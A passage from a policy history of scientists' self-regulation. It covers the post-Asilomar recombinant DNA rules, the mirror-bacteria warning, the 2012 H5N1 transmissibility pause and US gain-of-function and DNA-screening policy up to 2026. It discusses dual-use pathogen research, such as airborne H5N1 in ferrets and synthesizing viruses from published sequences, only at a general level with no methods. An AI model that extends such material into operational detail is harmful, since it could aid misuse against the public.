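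After that the rules changed about every three months. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with the E. coli strain K-12, which biologists used in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and Allan Campbell had proposed making the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. A working group rejected the proposal, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

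That June, the committee also declined to add a ban on using the technique to make biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 treaty already covered this. The committee lasted until 2019, when the NIH replaced it with a new one. Hammond (2020) says in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that few people outside American science noticed the change.

### Kits and hobbyists

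By the mid-1970s companies were selling the enzymes that laboratories had once purified themselves, and later they sold pre-measured kits. Schoolchildren now use one to make *E. coli* glow by adding a jellyfish gene. Hobbyists founded a network called DIYbio in 2008, and Genspace, a community laboratory where members of the public can do genetic engineering, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. A company called The Odin sells gene-editing kits by post for less than $200. Simple recombinant DNA work is now cheap, but making a dangerous organism still takes far more skill than following a kit's instructions.

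The NIH guidelines don't bind an American hobbyist who has no connection to an institution with NIH funding. This makes little difference for most hobby projects, because a funded laboratory doing the same experiment in *E. coli* K-12 would be exempt. It matters more for the dangerous work that the guidelines still restrict. Under the 2002 version, for example, a funded laboratory needs NIH approval to clone the gene for a very potent toxin (NIH, *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions*, 2002).

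Other laws do apply to hobbyists. It is a federal crime to make a biological weapon, or to possess listed pathogens and toxins without registering. The registration rules followed two incidents: in 1995 a man with no good reason to have plague bacteria ordered them by post, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Cambridge's ordinance covers anyone working in the city. California requires sellers to warn buyers not to use gene therapy kits on themselves. Germany forbids genetic engineering outside licensed facilities, so using a kit there that is legal in New York could bring a fine of up to €50,000.

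The practitioners' rules therefore applied mostly to professionals. The American laws that bind everybody owe more to crimes than to Asilomar.

### Critics and defenders

Critics mainly complain that scientists defined the question. Krimsky wrote in 1982 that the Asilomar organisers considered the hazards of experiments they wanted to do, but ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists turned a broad dispute about the purposes of genetic engineering into a technical one about laboratory safety, and that competition and commercial interests then helped to loosen the rules. Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) describes the scholar Ben Hurlbut's view that the public should collectively decide what a technology is for, instead of leaving this to people who stand to profit from it. Blue and Hogan argue that meetings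 modelled on Asilomar leave the public reacting to principles that experts have already written.

Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be. Pollack told Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

Defenders reply that the meeting could only have answered a narrow question. Berg and Baltimore credit its success to its focus on scientific issues, and Grace notes that a similar approach to stem cell research failed because the controversy wasn't about science. Berg also thought that scientists earned trust by raising the danger themselves, in front of reporters. Even so, a meeting 25 years after Asilomar, with many of the original organisers present, concluded that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Companies had too much at stake,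 and controversies such as the one over genetically modified food weren't only about containment.

Grace finds that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, so the precautions probably averted no disaster. She finds that they did improve laboratory safety, because many biologists had come from other fields and handled microbes in ways that shocked microbiologists. They also helped scientists avoid regulation, which is a benefit only if scientists regulate themselves better than a government would.

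I find the claim about safety easier to accept than the one about regulation.

Lobbying, the fight over local rules and the findings at Falmouth all helped stop the bills, which the scientists' own alarm had helped prompt. But the guidelines did let legislators decline to pass a law without leaving the research unregulated.

It is hard to know whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that the rules halve the rate. That would help a lot against a germ that causes stomach aches, but it would delay the escape of one that could destroy civilisation by only about a month. On the other side, Fredrickson fairly argues that nobody should judge the conference by the disasters that didn't happen, because the participants couldn't have known that they wouldn't.

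### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make, and asked scientists not to try. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror bacteria would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024). One signer, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but had stopped.

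The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quoted one immunologist who wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond to mirror bacteria and of the many drugs that might work against them.

In February 2025 scientists, funders and policymakers returned to Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Nearly 100 of them signed a statement, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, that opposed making mirror life until later studies give strong evidence that it wouldn't be severely dangerous. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make it. The 1975 participants had rejected a call to rule out some experiments permanently. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.

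Scientists give up less by holding back on mirror bacteria than they did by pausing recombinant DNA work in 1974. Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have done that month. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away and notes that they seem to have few substantial benefits. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning about them, told BBC Science Focus the year after it came out that researchers had neither the ingredients nor the recipe yet.

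It is harder to decide which earlier steps to stop. Single mirror molecules could make useful drugs, and the UN's scientific advisers consider their risks low, according to the United Nations University. But WHO (2026) warns that mirror genomes or full sets of mirror proteins could be key precursors of a living organism. It also says scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, while scientists writing in Think Global Health know of nobody who still aims to make them. Both may be right, since a laboratory can develop the components for other reasons.

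The scientists in Think Global Health say that self-restraint isn't enough and want governments to turn it into lasting policy. So far governments and funders have done little. The Biologist reports that Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and quotes a biosecurity expert disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, though nobody has a mirror organism to test it on.

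## The H5N1 bird flu experiments and the researchers' pause of 2012

In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium, which they modelled partly on the recombinant DNA pause of 1974. The biologists in 1974 had stopped before anyone did most of the experiments that worried them, whereas the influenza researchers stopped after two groups had finished the experiments in question and sent the results to journals.

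### Could bird flu spread between people?

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997, when it killed 6 of the 18 people known to have caught it in Hong Kong. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. Experts disagreed about how deadly the virus was. The virologist Peter Palese objected that the official count missed people who caught the virus without falling ill (quoted in Swazo 2013, *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*). Others thought a death rate of 30% to 80% was about right.

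H5N1 had circulated in birds for years without becoming contagious among people, and many influenza virologists suspected that it couldn't spread between mammals at all. Finding out would help governments decide whether to spend money on better vaccines and surveillance or on other threats. Virologists also hoped to learn which genetic changes to look for in birds, so that health officials would have some warning of a pandemic.

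The NIH paid two groups to study whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. In 2011 both groups reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Researchers often use ferrets to study human flu because the disease affects ferrets and people in similar ways.

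Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September as "very bad news" and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). The full findings were less frightening. His virus spread less easily than seasonal flu, and ferrets that had previously had seasonal flu were protected against it. Kawaoka's virus didn't kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Neither group could say whether its virus would spread between people, because nobody could ethically test that.

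### The fight over publication

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that people might misuse, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints this announcement and the other official statements.

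The members were unanimous and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared somebody could use the details to start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. The board couldn't enforce its advice, but the journals indicated they would follow it if the government found a way to share the withheld details with scientists who needed them.

Some biosecurity experts worried at least as much about accidents. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, called the possible consequences of an escape "stunning" (Medical Xpress, 2012). Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, thought bioterrorism was improbable but pointed out that even a release that didn't immediately cause a pandemic could start the virus evolving in a new direction.

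Virologists and officials objected to the board's advice. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University argued that the ferret results might not apply to people, and that adapting to ferrets might even have made the virus milder for humans. Others objected that an American board was deciding for the world. One scientist wrote that the issue "should not be decided by one country, but by all of us", in a set of comments that included Steinbruner's *A system for redacted papers*.

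The WHO had a more practical concern, that the research could discourage countries from sharing flu viruses. The two groups had worked with viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. Some poorer countries had stopped sharing samples freely, partly because they had learned that vaccine developers were getting the samples while they received nothing in return. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing both the viruses and the benefits. On 30 December the WHO warned that the new research must not undermine that agreement. Withholding the results from countries where H5N1 was killing people could have done so.

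The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security and agreed that publishing the shortened versions wouldn't work. Nobody had a system for deciding who could see the omitted details or for keeping them secret among laboratories in many countries. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the omitted parts, because the methods weren't new. The group preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the work and a review of laboratory safety.

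The argument that experts could fill in the gaps left by the cuts is weaker than it looks, because the best influenza laboratories were never the main worry. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, worried about people in the "Goldilocks zone", who could use the result but not find it themselves. He included vaccine companies and universities with poor safety practices as well as terrorists. This group was probably small, since the Congressional Research Service judged that repeating the work would take additional knowledge and skill even with the methods in hand. But a single accident by someone in the group could have killed a very large number of people.

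The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12–6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further corrections. The majority explained in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the revised papers did not seem to show how to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance, and feared that censorship by the United States would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They doubted that existing surveillance could detect a contagious strain in time for the data to be useful.

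Osterholm complained about the process in a letter to the NIH on 12 April, as Richards reported in *Flu Review Criticized*. It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to better information, because the papers, the evidence and the international pressure had all changed since December. The majority still thought the papers posed some risk of misuse. Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them, which the government still didn't have.

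### The Dutch export licence

The NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government held that, under European export controls, Fouchier still needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal.

David Heymann, who chaired Britain's Health Protection Agency, told a workshop that May that the Dutch had required an export licence because the published paper would omit part of the results. By his account, the American attempt to keep the details from the public had helped bring the paper under export controls. Murdock and Koepsell write that the licence delayed publication and complicated the plan to withhold details. Fouchier applied for and received the licence, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's.

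The advisory board and the WHO meeting could only make recommendations. The Dutch demand for an export licence was the only intervention in the dispute with legal force, and it was based on trade rules rather than a judgment about influenza. Fouchier's institution challenged it in court and lost in 2013. That October the European Society for Virology wrote to the European Commission about the issue. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

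### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, a month after the board's first recommendation, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced their pause in a letter that *Science* and *Nature* published simultaneously. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), for 60 days they would not do research with highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets.

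During the pause, other research on H5N1 could continue, and nobody had to destroy the new viruses. The letter contained nothing about delaying the two papers. Members of the advisory board had discussed a moratorium on publicising the results of such experiments. The researchers instead offered to stop the experiments, and the journals voluntarily held the papers back.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai in New York, whose centre held the NIH award that funded both groups, started the letter, and Keim promoted the idea. Fouchier admitted they were worried that governments might stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The NIH and other American agencies announced that they would observe the pause too, so researchers who depended on their money had little choice but to comply. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had paid for the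 experiments, said researchers didn't want an open-ended moratorium. Osterholm welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was far too short to work out an international plan.

Participants at the February meeting in Geneva asked the researchers to continue the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for future work, and the researchers agreed. In October the pause's three organisers argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) that some countries had now settled those conditions. A Dutch commission had found the original precautions in Rotterdam adequate, while Canada had decided that contagious H5N1 belonged in laboratories of the highest safety level, one level above those Fouchier and Kawaoka had used. The United States was still deciding. The organisers thought scientists in countries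 that hadn't made a decision should wait, but that it was unreasonable for everyone to wait for the last country.

On 23 January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the moratorium over. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier planned to restart work within weeks on the research that the NIH didn't fund. Kawaoka had to wait for new American funding rules. He told reporters that the danger already existed in nature and that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger", according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

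### A pause to explain or a pause to decide

The signatories stated their purpose openly in the 2012 letter, writing that they needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research" and the measures that kept it safe. A year later, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) again listed explaining the benefits first, ahead of describing the precautions and giving governments time to review their policies.

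To find out whether the work should continue, the pause would have needed someone without a stake in the answer to compare the risk of an accident with the value of the results, and signatories who were willing to give up the experiments if the answer was no. The 2012 letter named no finding that would have led them to do so. The Geneva meeting couldn't supply one either, because its organisers told participants to leave aside the wider debate and solve the immediate problems. The meeting concluded that research on how H5N1 spreads should continue.

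Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the moratorium "premature and irresponsible". He complained that nobody had done an independent assessment of risks and benefits, and that scientists and funders involved in the work had dominated the meetings. *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's paper, made a similar point in an editorial, arguing that the kind of numerical risk assessment common in the nuclear industry would have improved the debate. Such an assessment might not have settled the matter, though. The Congressional Research Service noted that there was no accepted way to calculate the probabilities, so competent analysts could reach different but equally valid conclusions.

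Defenders saw the pause as responsible restraint. Collins and Fauci praised the scientists' "great responsibility and flexibility". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to joint letter in Nature and Science*, Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London, who signed the letter, said it showed how seriously the signatories took their work. No law required the scientists to stop, but they extended a two-month pause to a year and told colleagues not to resume without their government's approval. *Nature*'s editorial also credited the year with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

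The pause can be read less favorably as a delaying tactic. The experiments were finished, the papers were with the journals, and the researchers wanted to prevent a government ban. Murdock and Koepsell describe the pause as a way to "buy time" for talks with the public and policymakers. The signatories also chose when to end it, over the objections of critics who said the main questions were unresolved.

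The evidence partly supports both readings, since people can make a real sacrifice for a self-interested reason. Judged by its purpose, the pause is better described as a holding action, because the researchers said they wanted time to explain work they already considered essential. Most of the biologists who paused in 1974 also expected to resume, but the Asilomar conference put some experiments off limits, whereas the influenza researchers ended their pause without ruling out any.

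### Approval at every stage

Blaming only the virologists would be unfair, because their funders and institutions had approved the work. Fouchier's laboratory had a Dutch government permit, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had approved its security, and the NIH had committed money for seven years. The advisory board found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

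These approvals mostly concerned whether the laboratories could contain a dangerous virus. Swazo concludes from the public record that nobody had asked whether this virus should be made before the experiments began, though he nonetheless defends the research on ethical grounds. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the United States had no general policy for work that made pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic. Lewis and colleagues likewise found that officials began to consider the danger of the information only after the papers reached the advisory board, by which time the choice was between publishing the results and trying to hide them.

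Universities weren't well placed to ask the question either. At the May 2012 workshop, Ann Arvin, Stanford's dean of research, said that biosafety committees weren't trained to estimate future threats, and that the expert on a pathogen was often the person proposing the experiment. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, Fauci told the same workshop that in decades of funding such research, the NIH had never concluded afterwards that it had funded or published something improperly. This could mean that its reviewers had chosen well, or had rarely looked for this kind of problem.

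Murdock and Koepsell think the NIH could have avoided some of the trouble by considering what the proposed methods might lead to, or by making Fouchier state this more clearly. The advisory board also wanted reviewers to catch such problems early, and the government announced a policy for this in the same week as the board's reversal. But a refusal from the NIH might not have prevented the experiments. Scientists in Rotterdam had been considering the question since 1997, and after the dispute Fouchier continued with funding from the European Union.

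## Government rules on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, while its advisory board was reconsidering the bird flu papers, the US government announced its first general policy on dual-use research, legitimate research whose results someone could use to do harm. The policy covered federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, anthrax and smallpox, but only if it might have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or defeating a vaccine. The funding agencies reviewed the research themselves. If they found a problem, they could require extra precautions, ask researchers to leave details out of a paper, or withdraw funding. In September 2014, a companion policy made universities responsible for part of the review.

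Scientists had drawn up the seven effects themselves. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, which had looked at the mousepox paper among others, listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought deserved review. The NSABB, the board that later handled the bird flu papers, reworked the list in 2007, and the government copied it almost word for word in 2012. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same seven effects to define the experiments that federal money may no longer pay for, although Fink's committee had wanted review rather than a ban.

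In February 2013, a month after the virologists ended their pause, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, issued a stricter rule for funding experiments meant to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, linked the rule to the bird flu dispute. Applicants had to show, among other things, that such a virus could arise in nature, that the question mattered to public health and that no safer method would answer it. Officials from across the department reviewed each proposal before the work began, so the NIH no longer decided alone. The rule applied only to H5N1 and, from that summer, another bird flu called H7N9.

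### The two camps of 2014

Three accidents in government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have inhaled live anthrax because colleagues had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment.

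On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists and policy experts who had met at Harvard, published a statement that used the accidents to argue against making new pandemic pathogens. Its signers included Thomas Inglesby and Richard Ebright, who had criticised the bird flu work, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard. The group wrote that American laboratories were reporting incidents with regulated pathogens more than twice a week. It wanted researchers to curtail such experiments until there was an objective, numerical assessment of the risks and benefits, and suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

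A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered within weeks. Its founders included the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who had objected to the advisory board's handling of the bird flu papers. The group argued that trained people in good laboratories could do the work safely, and that running those laboratories well was a better defence than limiting the experiments. It also doubted that anyone could do the assessment properly, because the benefits of research are often unexpected and take years to appear.

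Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk anyway that December. Records from American high-containment laboratories showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They took from published models a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work, and they thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam experiments, replied that his laboratory took far stronger precautions than the ones in those records, and he estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower. A few safe years in Rotterdam couldn't show who was right, since they were likely under either estimate.

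By then, on 17 October, the government had paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue. Officials blamed the accidents, and I see no reason to doubt that the accidents explain the timing. But the old smallpox vials on their own were only a reason to store samples more carefully, and it was the Cambridge group that had publicly connected them to flu experiments three months earlier. Officials also promised to study the risks and benefits before deciding on new rules, as the group had asked.

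The outcome was closer to what Scientists for Science wanted. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote an analysis of more than a thousand pages. In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The board accepted that some experiments shouldn't be done at all but didn't name any.

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for "potential pandemic pathogens", those likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many seriously ill. A department committee reviewed proposals to enhance such pathogens and advised the funding agency. Work to develop vaccines was exempt. The NIH decided which proposals to send, and by 2021 the committee had reviewed three. They included new flu experiments by the two groups that had started the dispute in 2011. The public learned about these experiments from a reporter at *Science*.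 Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that the reviewers' names and reasoning were not public.

### Wuhan and the 2024 policy

The NIH had also paid for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. NIH staff hadn't sent that work to the committee, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that one of the altered viruses had made mice sicker than the original did. It also said the project's viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

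The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, but the dispute over it made the 2017 framework hard to defend. That framework let an experiment's funders decide that nobody else needed to review it. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, prompted by the pandemic and concern over the Wuhan grants, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a repost of *Science*'s report. The new policy covered many more pathogens and kept a stricter, department-level review for work that might produce one capable of causing a pandemic. It was narrower than a version the government had proposed the year before. Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about the risky projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*.

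The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On 5 May, the day before it did, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop fairly safe and useful studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

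The deadline passed in September 2025 with no policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before the agency let him go that August, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". Meanwhile, 40 projects were on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new rules.

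### The 2026 ban

The White House science office approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, and the government published it eight days later. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described it in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Under earlier rules, reviewers weighed the risks of such research against its benefits and could approve it.

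The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the old lists of pathogens and applies to any biological agent that can cause harm. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine against it
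- making it resist drugs or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge of patients large enough to impair the health system. The 2011 bird flu experiments would almost certainly qualify. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, so the US banned funding for that work within twenty months of scientists' December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria.

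Another category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Federal money can pay for it only after a single new review body has recommended the project, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The reviewers must make sure that the work won't become the forbidden kind. They include specialists in biosafety, medicine, law enforcement and ethics, must have no conflicts of interest, and should normally answer within 90 days. The government must disclose their names, and they must report publicly each year on their recommendations.

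A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If approved work unexpectedly starts to look like the forbidden kind, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole university. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the law against defrauding the government.

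Privately funded work remains legal. A university that takes federal money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report risky private projects to its main federal funder every year. Companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping everybody would take an act of Congress, and left a working group to explore the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that there is no general federal law on laboratory safety, apart from the rules on possessing certain listed pathogens and toxins.

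The drafters also left most AI work alone. Scientists may use federal money to build and use software that designs new biological agents, as long as no foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that a government group will monitor this field instead. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a designed agent. Drawing the line there is practical because a file can't infect anyone, but the information in a design could still be hazardous, and the policy's own definition of harmful consequences includes information hazards.

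Scientific societies objected mainly to the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) wrote that the line between the forbidden category and the "potential" one was ambiguous and the penalty high, and that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The complaint about ambiguity is fair. One category requires "a substantial risk" of a bad outcome, the other requires only that experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and there is no numerical threshold between them. A scientist can also lose funding for failing to recognise that an experiment has crossed the line, so the safest course is to avoid experiments near it.

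Lipsitch, who had spent twelve years asking for stricter rules, told *Science* that the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, also quoted Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, who thought officials meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. ASPR denies any such intention in its official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Detailed guidance, which might show who is right, was due in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Under the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already on hold stay on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place.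 In August the NIH also proposed replacing its 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines with one policy for all biohazards (NIH, 2026).

### Accidents, COVID-19 and the scientists

The dispute over COVID-19's origin probably did more to change the rules than either group of scientists. The critics had most of their arguments by 2014. They repeated them in 2018 and 2019, when the government was approving new flu experiments, and little changed. After the pandemic, the government widened the rules and then banned the work. The Cambridge group had asked for a halt until somebody had assessed the risks, which is much less than a permanent ban on funding. Politicians were still arguing about Wuhan when the policy came out. The next day, a Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH institute that had paid for the work there.

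The 2014 accidents had a smaller effect. They explain when the pause began, but they were failures of ordinary laboratory practice, and the framework that ended the pause three years later dealt with a type of experiment.

The critics did influence details of the policy. They had complained that reviewers were anonymous, and the policy no longer allows that. Ebright, who signed the Cambridge statement, also founded the campaign group Biosafety Now with Nickels, the contractor who reviewed the drafts. Nickels left almost a year before the policy appeared, so it's hard to say how much of his advice survived.

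Scientists for Science succeeded in 2016 and 2017, when the advisory board and HHS settled on a narrow rule. That success may have hurt the group later, because the 2017 framework left so much to the funders' judgment that its defenders had little to cite in its support once the public lost confidence in the funders.

### How far the work is from cheap

All of these rules depend on the people doing the work having something to lose, such as a grant or a laboratory. That is still largely the case. Making a virus more transmissible means repeatedly growing live virus, changing it and testing the result in animals, without catching it. This takes a high-containment laboratory with controlled airflow, expensive animal facilities and people with years of training. Much of what they know is unwritten, so a newcomer can't learn it from a paper.

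Cheaper DNA has removed a different barrier, the need for a sample. A scientist who wanted to study a virus once had to get it from a patient, an animal or another laboratory, and governments could guard the collections. In 2002 a team in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by post. Canadian scientists later did the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to be extinct in nature. Both teams were experienced virologists copying viruses that had already existed. Being able to order DNA doesn't give someone the knowledge to improve a virus or to judge whether an attempt has worked.

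AI may also reduce the know-how this research requires. According to an open letter of June 2026, some systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. But its signers called the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed". Carrying out a procedure is harder than answering questions about it, and also requires a laboratory.

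### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to make a pathogen without a sample needs its DNA, so the companies that make DNA are well placed to detect misuse. They recognized this before the government made any rule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first steps toward screening to the poliovirus work. By the mid-2000s companies could use software that compares an order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the sequence and the customer. Screening was voluntary, and because it costs money, a company that skipped it could charge less.

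Government rules followed slowly. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that would require scientists with government life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, the executive order told officials to revise or replace this framework too, within 90 days, and they missed that deadline as well.

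On 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise. They asked Congress to make screening compulsory, in its current session, for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. They also wanted sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace dangerous orders that got past screening, including orders split into harmless-looking pieces.

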